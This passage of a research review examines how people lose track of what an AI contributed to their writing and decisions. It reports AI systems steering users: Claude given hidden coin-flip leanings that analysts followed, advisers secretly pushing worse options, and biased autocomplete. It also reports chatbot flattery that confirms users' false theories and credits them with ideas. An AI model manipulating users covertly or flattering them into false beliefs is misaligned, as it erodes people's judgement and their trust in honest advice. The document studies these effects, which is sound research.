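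The model uses the same values of *s* and *β* for all four kinds of work, so it cannot reproduce the worst result. If participants never remembered a source and guessed "with AI" 43 percent of the time, they would correctly identify about 43 percent of the AI's ideas. They correctly identified only 37.7 percent of the AI's ideas that they had put into their own sentences. Something must have pushed them towards the wrong answer, most likely the sentences they had written themselves.

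Participants mistook the AI's ideas for their own more often than the reverse. Averaged over who wrote the sentence, they claimed about 42 percent of the AI's ideas and credited the AI with about 22 percent of their own. For sentences, they made both errors at about the same rate, roughly 15 percent. When they had no memory of who wrote a sentence, they tended to guess that the AI had (*β* = 0.60). But people who have an AI write up their own ideas may also underestimate their contribution. When the AI had written the sentence, participants credited it with 36 percent of the ideas that were theirs.

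Nobody in this experiment worked with another person, so it cannot show whether AI confuses people's memory more than a human partner would. The ideas were also very short, and participants produced 40 of them in one session, whereas Ana has a single connected argument. She will probably remember that she asked a chatbot about it. She is more likely to forget where particular parts came from, such as the decision to judge fairness by the effect on poorer residents as a group. Authors need to remember this kind of detail when a journal asks them to declare how they used AI in a manuscript they drafted months earlier.

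### Judging one's own share

Researchers can also compare what people believe they contributed with a record of what they did, instead of testing memory after a delay. Treuillier and Lalanne found that heavy reliance on AI was linked to misjudged authorship. They call users' awareness of their actual authorship "authorship calibration", and found that it varied greatly from one user to another. They worry especially about students, because a student who misjudges what they contributed may also misjudge what they have learned and choose the wrong way to study. But the link between reliance and misjudged authorship is a correlation, so relying on AI may make people lose track of their contribution, or people who keep poor track of it may be more willing to rely on AI.

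People's impressions of how much they contributed are somewhat related to how much they did contribute. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) studied 302 people writing with a language model. Those whose confidence in their own ability stayed stable contributed more of the text and felt they had contributed more.

### Taking found knowledge for one's own

People can remember that they looked something up and still overrate what they know without help. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some participants to search online for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, and others not to search. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated fields, and the people who had searched rated themselves more highly. Adrian Ward, in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021),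 found that people who used Google to answer general-knowledge questions overestimated how much they would know without it. Some believed they had remembered answers they had just found.

Experiments with chatbots have found related kinds of overconfidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a study in which Fernandes and colleagues gave people problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and let them use an AI. Participants scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, this difference shrank or disappeared. However, participants were estimating how well they had done with the AI's help, not how well they could do alone.

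*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) came closer to that second question. In the study, 85 people learned with different versions of an AI assistant, and their effort, confidence and learning did not rise and fall together. The version with "future-self explanations" brought people's perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding, but it took more mental effort. The version with guided hints produced the most learning. To test for Fisher, Goddu and Keil's effect directly, researchers would have to let people use a chatbot on one topic and then ask how well they could explain an unrelated topic without it.

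### The LLM fallacy

In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) propose that people who work with a large language model (LLM) often treat the result as evidence of what they could do alone. Someone who gets a working program from a chatbot might conclude that they can program. Kim and colleagues expect this "LLM fallacy" when the AI does something that normally takes expertise, the exchange is so smooth that people lose track of who did what, and the result reads like skilled work. People can make the mistake even when everything the AI produced is correct.

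This is still a hypothesis. Kim and colleagues support it with patterns they see in coding, hiring and education and with studies of related effects, but they say these observations are not a controlled test of it. They suggest comparing people's sense of their own competence to their actual performance, both with and without AI, while varying how visible the AI's help is.

At least one experiment suggests the opposite. Lee, Yin and colleagues found that relying on AI lowered professionals' self-efficacy, meaning their confidence in their own abilities. People who paste in a chatbot's answer can hardly overlook where it came from, so the LLM fallacy, if it is real, may be more common when the two contributions are harder to separate, such as when a person and an AI keep revising each other's suggestions over a long exchange.

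### Attribution laundering

A chatbot may also mislead users about what they contributed. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026), an essay written with Anthropic's Claude, uses the term "attribution laundering" for exchanges in which a chatbot does the thinking and then credits the user with the insight. Suppose Ana had typed only that the traffic was awful, and the chatbot had replied, "You've put your finger on the real problem: drivers don't pay for the delay they cause." A week later, she might remember the compliment and think the first step of the argument was hers.

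Tuor suspects that chatbots give users undeserved credit because of how companies train them. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A reply that praises the user's point is more pleasant than one that calls it confused, so people may choose it more often. The essay cites research showing that chatbots flatter people and agree with them too readily, but it has no measurements of how often chatbots give users undeserved credit or whether users believe it.

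The essay's most direct evidence is the record of how Tuor and Claude wrote it. Colours show who originated each idea, with 28 percent of the text marked as human and 72 percent as AI, and an appendix lists Tuor's prompts. In one prompt, he corrected two mistakes in Claude's colouring. Claude had credited him with noticing a gap in the research that Claude had found, which is the error the essay describes. It had also made the opposite error by not crediting him with the idea of colour-coding the text. Tuor later suspected that "high-leverage conceptual moves", a phrase in the essay about his own contributions, also gave him undeserved credit, so he was unsure where his contribution ended even with the full history available.

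One writer's chat history cannot show how common attribution laundering is or whether it changes what people remember. An experiment could test the effect on memory by having a chatbot give two groups the same argument, with an opening line that credits the user in only one group. If the credited group claimed more of the steps as their own a week later, the opening line would be the likely cause.

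## Do people claim as their own judgement what an AI steered them to?

Forgetting that a chatbot supplied an idea matters little unless the chatbot changed what the person decided. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to know what people would have decided if the AI had taken the other side, and chat logs don't contain that information. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, two of whom work at Anthropic, addressed this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by choosing the AI's opinions at random. They had 50 professional analysts carry out a statistical study with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, and then asked the analysts to explain their choices.

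### A coin flip behind the advice

All the analysts practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. They had passed a test on it, and 90 percent called themselves proficient or expert, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

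The analysts' client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40 percent of the farms had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or end it. It would judge the service by whether it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but it did not define productivity. Each analyst had to submit an estimate, a margin of error and a recommendation to extend the service, end it or try it for another year.

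The analysts had to make four judgement calls to reach an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Chose what the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
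| How to compare farms | Compare the change over time at farms that joined with the change at farms that did not | Compare farms directly and adjust for other differences between them | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The full membership | 81% |
| How to average | Count every farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. Suppose the advice raised yield per hectare by 6 percent, but farms spent so much more on fertiliser that yield per dollar rose by only 2 percent. Two analysts could then make opposite recommendations without either making a mistake. One who thought the cooperative existed to grow food could use the first figure and recommend a roll-out, while one who thought it existed to support farmers' incomes could use the second and recommend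 ending the service.

For each analyst, a virtual coin determined which option Claude would lean towards on each of the four decisions and on the recommendation. A hidden instruction told Claude to treat these leanings as its own opinions, to raise each one when the work reached that point, and to make the strongest case the data allowed. It also forbade Claude to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and allowed it to change its mind if the evidence clearly went the other way. The analysts could see that Claude had opinions but did not know that a coin had determined them.

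### How often the analysts followed

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts went with Claude's lean 86 percent of the time. Analysts who ignored Claude would still have matched its lean half the time by chance, so Herdağdelen and colleagues also compared the share who chose an option when Claude favoured it with the share who chose the same option when Claude opposed it. The difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 83.

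The two figures are consistent. Analysts went against Claude in 14 percent of decisions. If they did so because of a firm preference, then in roughly another 14 percent they must have had an equally firm preference that matched Claude's recommendation. The remaining 72 percent of decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

Analysts who already had a view often gave it up when Claude disagreed. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before Claude did. Analysts switched in 60 percent of the cases where Claude disagreed, compared with 6 percent of those where it agreed. One analyst read the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan before involving Claude. Claude then argued for something different on two of the four decisions, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

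But in 77 percent of decisions Claude spoke first, so there was no stated view to overturn, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The researchers think that many analysts had not yet formed an opinion. In 39 percent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Claude seldom explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option. The paper attributes Claude's influence to "making the case for only one option".

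Claude's direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When it leaned towards a roll-out, 54 percent of analysts recommended one, compared with 36 percent when it leaned against. The paper puts the effect at 17 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By then each analyst had an estimate that either cleared the board's threshold or didn't, so the recommendation was less open to argument. The researchers also tested whether Claude's lean led people to recommend something their own estimate did not support, and that result was inconclusive too (23 points, p = 0.110).

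The earlier decisions had already strongly influenced the final recommendation, though. Among analysts who recommended either a roll-out or an end to the service, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted the recommendation 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance, and it needs repeating with more people. But the result is plausible, because an analyst could dismiss Claude's opinion of the advisory service and still reach a conclusion that depended on Claude's opinion about how to measure productivity.

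### What the trial leaves open

The analysts had some grounds for following Claude. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and six of them made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used Claude. The eleven also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But 新智元 reports that they had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits, and eleven people are too few for a precise comparison. An analyst who noticed that Claude's code was better than their own would have had some reason to trust its advice on method as well. But Claude's skill at coding was not evidence that it could judge whether a cooperative should care more about food or income.

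The experiment had only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. The researchers also instructed Claude to argue for a side, which ordinary users don't ask for, and they registered their plan for analysing the results only after the first 17 participants had begun. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far people followed the AI, but a trial of 50 people could easily have missed such a difference.

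Claude also favours particular options without such instructions. In a check with no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. In the trial, a coin flip decided which way Claude steered each analyst, so the analysts' errors and preferences would partly cancel out. In ordinary use Claude would push most of them the same way, and a manager who saw ten analysts agree might mistake this for ten independent judgements.

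No analyst worked with a human colleague who argued for one side, so it is unknown whether Claude was more persuasive than a person would have been. Experts were open to this kind of influence long before AI. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale showed estate agents and students round a house and gave different participants different listing prices. The listing price affected the agents' valuations about as much as the students', but the agents were much less likely to admit that they had used it.

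### Were the analysts unaware?

After the task, 52 percent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than Claude's, and 35 percent rated it mostly or entirely theirs. The researchers also asked them why they had chosen one option over the other in each decision, without letting them look back at their conversations with Claude. In their answers, 77 percent repeated at least one of Claude's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned Claude. Analysts who had followed Claude on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as those who had resisted at least once (71 and 73 on a scale of 0 to 100).

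Claude openly stated its opinion in the conversation and gave reasons, and the analysts read them and replied. Afterwards they recalled most of their decisions accurately. No analyst suspected that someone had assigned Claude its opinions, but they could see that it had them. Many commentators nevertheless took the findings to mean that Claude had planted ideas in people's minds without their noticing. According to 新智元, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called it classic subliminal manipulation. 新智元's own report compares the trial to the film *Inception*.

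The 15 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the questionnaire asked analysts for their reasons, not where they got them. An analyst who found Claude's argument convincing should repeat it when asked why, since that tells the board more than "Because Claude suggested it". Zindulka and colleagues asked people directly where each idea had come from, and many got it wrong. The analysts might have answered that question much more accurately than their explanations suggest.

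The 52 percent of analysts who rated the recommendation as more their own were not obviously mistaken either. Claude had the least direct influence on that decision, and the analysts had done a good deal themselves by spending an hour on the data, comparing the estimate with the board's threshold and deciding what to advise. But they probably underestimated how much their advice depended on four earlier choices that they had barely considered.

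Claude's arguments for the opposite options worked just as well on other analysts, which complicates the more charitable reading that Claude simply persuaded people with honest arguments. Anyone who had weighed both sides of such an evenly balanced question would probably say that it could have gone either way, and might add that Claude had proposed the option they chose. Herdağdelen and colleagues say that participants' accounts often did not reflect how much the agent's leanings had determined their choices.

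Some analysts may not have been persuaded. One replied "let use you recomendation", which accepts the recommendation without endorsing the argument. If that analyst later gave Claude's argument as the reason for the choice, the explanation would be false, because the real reason was Claude's recommendation. People can give such explanations sincerely. The trial cannot show how many did so, and the paper leaves open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

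The researchers could also have asked analysts where each reason came from, to test whether they had forgotten the source, and what they would have chosen if Claude had argued for the other option. On average, the answer to the second question should have been "the other option" in about 72 percent of decisions. If analysts guessed 20 percent, they would be greatly overestimating their independence, even if they remembered everything Claude had written.

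Whichever explanation is right, an analyst's signature is less informative in practice than it seems. Turner, who writes about data analysis, worries about work that looks sound but rests on choices its author hardly thought about. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why those choices fit the question and how different ones would change the conclusion. This standard requires the analyst to understand and answer for the choices, which an analyst could do even after taking every one of them from Claude. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who only looks for errors would not notice the problem, because there is no error to find.

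People can also approve of an adviser that works against them. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden aim of steering people towards a worse option, such as an overpriced subscription or blaming themselves after a quarrel. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the 233 participants became much more likely to prefer the worse options, by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. In those decisions, 97.5 percent of people with a neutral adviser called it helpful, compared with 87 percent of those whose adviser had a hidden aim and 79 percent of those whose adviser also used established influence tactics. The difference suggests that a few people sensed something wrong, but most did not, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an AI did not steer their judgement.

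### Assistants that finish the sentence

Claude argued for its opinions in the analysts' trial, but an AI writing assistant can also influence people without arguing, by suggesting what to write next. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants argued for that side more often, and their answers in a later attitude survey moved in the same direction.

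The survey result is more important because people's reported opinions changed as well as their texts. A person may accept a suggested phrase to save time without changing what they believe.

Several of the same researchers then extended the work to politics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in Science Advances in March 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. As they typed, an AI assistant suggested continuations that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant held attitudes closer to that side.

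Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were slanted or that their own views had changed. Mor Naaman, a Cornell University information scientist and one of the researchers, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The finding is better evidence of unawareness than the analysts' explanations, because the researchers asked participants about the bias and its influence. Still, someone who comes to agree with a suggestion will find it more reasonable, and so may be less likely to call it biased.

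Warning participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because both kinds of warning had offered some protection in earlier research on misinformation. The result limits what better source memory could achieve, since a person who knows that an AI is biased and remembers which sentences it suggested may still hold the opinion it nudged them towards.

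To test whether the suggestions influenced people simply by presenting new arguments, the researchers showed some participants similar points as ordinary text, without an assistant. The text had less influence than the assistant did. Receiving the points while writing one's own sentences seems to matter, perhaps because people take a view more seriously once they have expressed it as theirs.

The size of the effect is less certain. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, an automated news summary, reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale of 1 to 5, and says attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If that is right, it weakens a defence like Druckenmiller's, that he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions, because a writer who rejects a suggestion has still read it. The experiments also measured attitudes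 soon after people wrote, and the effect may fade over weeks.

### Cognitive surrender

There is no agreed correct answer on the death penalty or for the analysts' four decisions. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave used problems with agreed correct answers. They propose the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

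Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave the right answer or a wrong one.

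People consulted the assistant on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made them more confident, even when they had made errors. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. This improved performance overall, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice, and those who enjoy thinking hard were less likely to.

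The fall in accuracy is the most revealing result, because someone who uses an AI only when it is right can only gain from it. Checking a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem takes one addition, so people who accept one have most likely not checked it. The analysts had no such quick check, which makes the word "surrender" harder to justify in their case. They may have thought carefully about Claude's argument and found no flaws because it had none.

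Shaw and Nave's participants may have been more confident because they trusted the assistant, or because they mistook its fluency for their own understanding. Confidence ratings alone cannot distinguish the two, so they do not show whether participants thought of the answers as their own work.

### "It wasn't me"

In all these experiments, the researchers had the AI take a side. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead examined ordinary use, in about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls a person disempowered if talking to Claude makes their beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from the values they actually hold, or leads them to act against those values. Another copy of Claude rated how likely this was in each conversation, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones.

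Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The rates were highest when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers observed that users typically handed over their judgement without Claude pushing them towards a choice of its own. They asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and accepted the reply with little resistance.

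These low rates are compatible with the 86 percent in the analysts' trial. The study first excluded purely technical conversations, such as help with coding, and much of the analysts' work was similar. A rater who saw Claude recommend yield per hectare, with sensible reasons, would have no reason to mark the exchange as disempowering. The ratings also measure only whether a conversation could distort someone's values, since one conversation seldom shows what the person valued beforehand.

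Some users later disowned what Claude had written. In about 50 cases, people appeared to have sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, usually to a partner, a former partner or a relative. Many regretted it at once. They said the messages felt inauthentic or wrote "I should have listened to my intuition", and some wrote "it wasn't me". These users had asked for the message, read it and chosen to send it, so in one sense it was them. They may have meant that the words didn't sound like them, or that the message expressed a decision they had never really made. They may also have been refusing blame after a quarrel.

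It is impossible to say how often this happens, because the researchers could see regret only if the user came back and typed it. Users whose messages were well received had little reason to do that. They may have thought of the message as their own, or never thought about it.

In another 50 or so cases, people had come to hold false and often elaborate beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and appeared to have acted on them, some by cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships. Most of them continued to hold those beliefs. The same difference appears in users' ratings of their conversations, although few people leave ratings and those who do may not be typical. Users who seemed to have acted on distorted values, or to have sent something they would not otherwise have sent, rated their conversations positively less often than average, but those who had adopted false beliefs still rated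 theirs favourably.

This may be partly because many of these beliefs began with the user. Distorted beliefs most often developed through flattery, when a user offered a speculative theory and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". The Transmitter describes experiments in which people often called flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair" when the chatbots had only repeated the users' own views. A user in that position is right that the idea was theirs, but mistakenly counts Claude's agreement as a second opinion.

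## What produces the feeling of being the author of a thought?

Some Claude users wrote "it wasn't me" about messages they had chosen to send. Some people with schizophrenia experience thought insertion, in which they know that a thought is occurring in their mind, but it seems to them that somebody else is thinking it. So something more than having a thought must produce the feeling of being its author. Experiments suggest that this feeling can mislead healthy people too.

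### Thoughts that seem to be someone else's

Gallagher (2016), in *Agency and Ownership in the Case of Thought Insertion*, explains the usual analysis with an example about movement. If someone pushes you from behind, you know that you are the one moving, which Gallagher calls a sense of ownership, but you lack a sense of agency, the awareness of having started the movement. "Ownership" means much less here than in questionnaires about AI. Ana has this sense of ownership for every step of the chatbot's argument as she reads, because the reading happens in her head. A sense of agency over a thought is close to felt authorship.

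G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham hold that people with inserted thoughts keep the sense of ownership but lose the sense of agency. Others have argued that the sense of ownership breaks down instead. Gallagher (2015) replied in *Relations Between Agency and Ownership in the Case of Schizophrenic Thought Insertion* that these critics use a more demanding idea of ownership, one that depends on agency, so the disruption still begins with agency.

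Stephens and Graham think people infer the feeling of being the author of a thought. A person judges whether the thought fits their understanding of themselves, and if it doesn't, concludes that someone else is responsible. Gallagher objects that people normally have some awareness of deliberating while they are doing it, so they don't have to work out afterwards, from evidence, what they were doing. He believes that in thought insertion this awareness fails, so the thought feels alien before the person draws any conclusion about it.

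If people judge authorship by fit, an argument that suits Ana's politics could come to feel like her own work. If the feeling comes instead from being aware of working something out, reading the chatbot's five steps should not produce it, however well they suit her.

### Wegner and Wheatley's three conditions

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley also treat authorship as an inference, but from different clues. Suppose you look at a tree on a windless day and think that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If you looked away and back and the same thing happened again, you would soon feel that you were somehow moving the branch. You would not feel this if the branch had moved before you thought of it, if something else had moved instead, or if you had noticed someone shaking the tree.

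Wegner and Wheatley propose that people are in the same position with their own actions. They feel that they willed an act when three conditions hold:

- **Priority:** the thought of the act comes shortly before it.
- **Consistency:** the thought matches the act.
- **Exclusivity:** no other likely cause is in view.

As Nahmias (2005) notes, the theory draws on David Hume's account of how people perceive causes. Hume thought we never see one billiard ball make another move, only that one movement regularly follows the other. On this view, the feeling of will is a conclusion about what caused an act, and it can be wrong.

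The theory also offers an explanation of the voices people hear in schizophrenia. If someone is chatting about the weather and suddenly has the thought "Eat the wax fruit", it matches none of their aims, so they may hear it as another person speaking.

To test the first condition, Wegner and Wheatley tried to make people claim a movement that someone else had produced. Each of 51 students sat opposite a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Both rested their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. About every 30 seconds, music in the student's headphones signaled them to stop. The student then rated the stop on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

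The students also heard words, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials the partner followed recorded instructions to bring the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds, or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

Students gave these forced stops an average rating of 52. They gave higher ratings when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. The students probably had not steered towards the toys, because when the partner let them stop freely, hearing a toy's name did not bring their stops any closer to it.

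The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The partner could not always force the stop, so the researchers had only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four. Students also rated their free stops at just 56, so they seem to have been unsure about every stop. They were moving the board too, so a rating near the middle fairly describes a joint action. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a movement feels more intended to people who have just been thinking about where it ends up.

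Wegner's group later found a similar effect when the other possible cause was a computer. People tried to stop a square moving across a screen, knowing that the computer might stop it instead. They claimed more authorship when the researchers had primed them with the position where the square stopped. Aarts (2005) argues more generally that people feel they caused an effect when they had it in mind while acting, and that this feeling is sometimes an illusion.

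Knoblich and Repp (2009) find Wegner's account "a bit pessimistic" because it gives little weight to the mechanisms by which people accurately recognize what they have caused. They prefer a theory in which intentions exist at three levels (distant plans, immediate aims and the control of movement), and interactions between these levels produce different cues to authorship. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that movement can override the result. People very confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted beforehand when they had reached them through the wrong movement.

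### Giving one's own answers away

If people feel less that an action is their own when they can see another possible cause, they should sometimes disown things they did themselves. This happened with facilitated communication, in which a helper steadied the hand of a person with autism or cerebral palsy at a keyboard. People who had never spoken appeared to type sentences and long reports. Then researchers gave the helper and the client different questions through headphones, and the typed answers matched the helper's questions. Hundreds of helpers had been sure the words came from the client, and it is unlikely that so many were lying.

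Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), reproduced the error with students who had no such disabilities. Nineteen students each placed two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a partner rested two fingers on top. The student had to sense the partner's tiny muscle movements and press whichever key the partner wanted. The partner was again working for the researchers and heard no questions.

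The students correctly answered 87 percent of the easy questions, such as "Are there 15 months in a year?" Yet every student credited the partner with some of the influence on their answers, 36 percent on average. In a follow-up with 66 students, those who had watched a film promoting the technique credited the partner with 41 percent, compared with 24 percent for those who had watched a film debunking it. The films had no detectable effect on how many questions the students answered correctly.

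Some of the credit people gave their partners may reflect caution, since zero was at the end of the scale and the experimenters had told even the sceptical group that the technique might work. But in all three experiments with a partner, the number of correct answers was almost unrelated to how much credit people gave the partner. Wegner and colleagues conclude that one process produces the answer and another attributes it to someone.

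People who think through a problem with a chatbot could make this mistake too. Someone who supplies most of the reasoning over a long exchange might credit the chatbot with it, because the chatbot is a plausible author. If the findings from the two films apply here, people who think highly of AI should credit the chatbot with more of their own reasoning than sceptics who contributed just as much. Neither prediction seems to have been tested directly.

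### Defending answers one never gave

Wegner and Wheatley accept that priority is not essential, because people sometimes claim they intended an act when they could only have known about it afterwards. People may also explain why they did it, which psychologists call confabulation when the explanation is sincere but false. Confabulation is usually hard to prove, since only the person knows what they were thinking. A group at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they had not made.

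In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at once, and no more than 26 percent when suspicions they mentioned later were counted. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

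Most people explained the swapped choices as readily as their real ones. Raters who did not know which explanations were for swapped choices found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped face had, so their explanation could not have been the reason for their choice. Others described the face they had originally picked, so their explanations still reflected something of the real choice. One participant, for example, said that a solemn-looking woman had smiled.

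Johansson told the British Psychological Society that follow-up interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it.

Most people care little about strangers' faces, so the group next tested moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. As people turned the pages, a slip carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and revealed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

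Each participant faced two reversals. Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one. Fifty-three percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Those who noticed a problem said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports a later experiment in which 54 people corrected 61 percent of the changes, though 72 percent of participants missed at least one of the three they faced.

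People with strong views corrected more of the reversals, but participants missed 31 percent of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale, so a lack of real opinions may not fully explain the misses. Hall and colleagues add that if such answers don't count as real attitudes, a great many ordinary surveys don't measure real attitudes either.

A more generous interpretation is that participants made a sensible mistake by trusting the form over a faint sense that something was wrong. A form with their own mark on it is normally excellent evidence of what people answered, and almost nobody has reason to suspect a trick. But that would explain only why participants accepted the answer, not why they then gave reasons for it as though they had held it all along.

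The mistake can also change what people believe. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 students, and then another 232, rate political statements on a tablet. The tablet moved two of each student's answers to the other side of the scale. Half the students only read their answers aloud, and half also explained them. Both groups accepted about half of the altered answers.

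Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. In the two experiments combined, students who had accepted an altered answer and only read it aloud moved about 20 points towards it on a 100-point scale within minutes, and were still about 10 points closer after a week. Those who had also explained it moved about 30 points within minutes, and were still about 20 points closer after a week. At that point, 41 to 47 percent of the altered answers that students had accepted were on the opposite side from the student's first answer, compared with 12 to 17 percent of answers that nobody had altered.

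The shift appeared in both experiments, but the evidence that giving reasons increased it is weaker. Students who had to explain themselves corrected somewhat more of the altered answers, so the answers they still accepted may have been ones they already cared less about. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points in each experiment, which was not statistically significant. Among those who accepted an answer, talking about it for longer had no detectable effect. The effects of choice blindness also do not always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that people came to like a swapped face more, but according to Strandberg and colleagues this had disappeared a week later.

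These students invented reasons for a position that wasn't theirs, whereas Ana reached hers by reading reasons that someone else had supplied. The students are more like someone who signs an AI's draft after a quick look and then has to defend it. The signed draft is evidence to that person that they hold the view, as the marked form was for the students, and if they give new reasons when a colleague asks why, they may come to believe it. Researchers could measure how many people do this by swapping passages in AI drafts that people had already approved.

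### Four ways of working with AI

Wegner and Wheatley's conditions concern acts that last a second or two, so applying them to a piece of reasoning extends the theory beyond its original scope. They still predict clear differences between four common ways of using AI.

Autocomplete comes closest to the experiment with the toys. In that experiment, a word in the headphones made the student think of a swan just before the cursor reached it. Autocomplete similarly makes the writer think of a phrase just before it joins the sentence. The writer then presses a key and sees the words they were thinking of appear, and the only rival explanation is some faint grey text. This roughly meets all three conditions, even if the writer would never have thought of the phrase alone.

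People who ask an AI to expand their own outline already had the main points in mind, so they can recognise them in the draft. They hadn't thought of the reasons and examples that the AI added. The delay between outline and draft may also matter. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that a thought can precede the act by no more than about 3 to 30 seconds, unless the person brings it to mind again. People who reread their outline just before seeing the draft should therefore feel more like its author.

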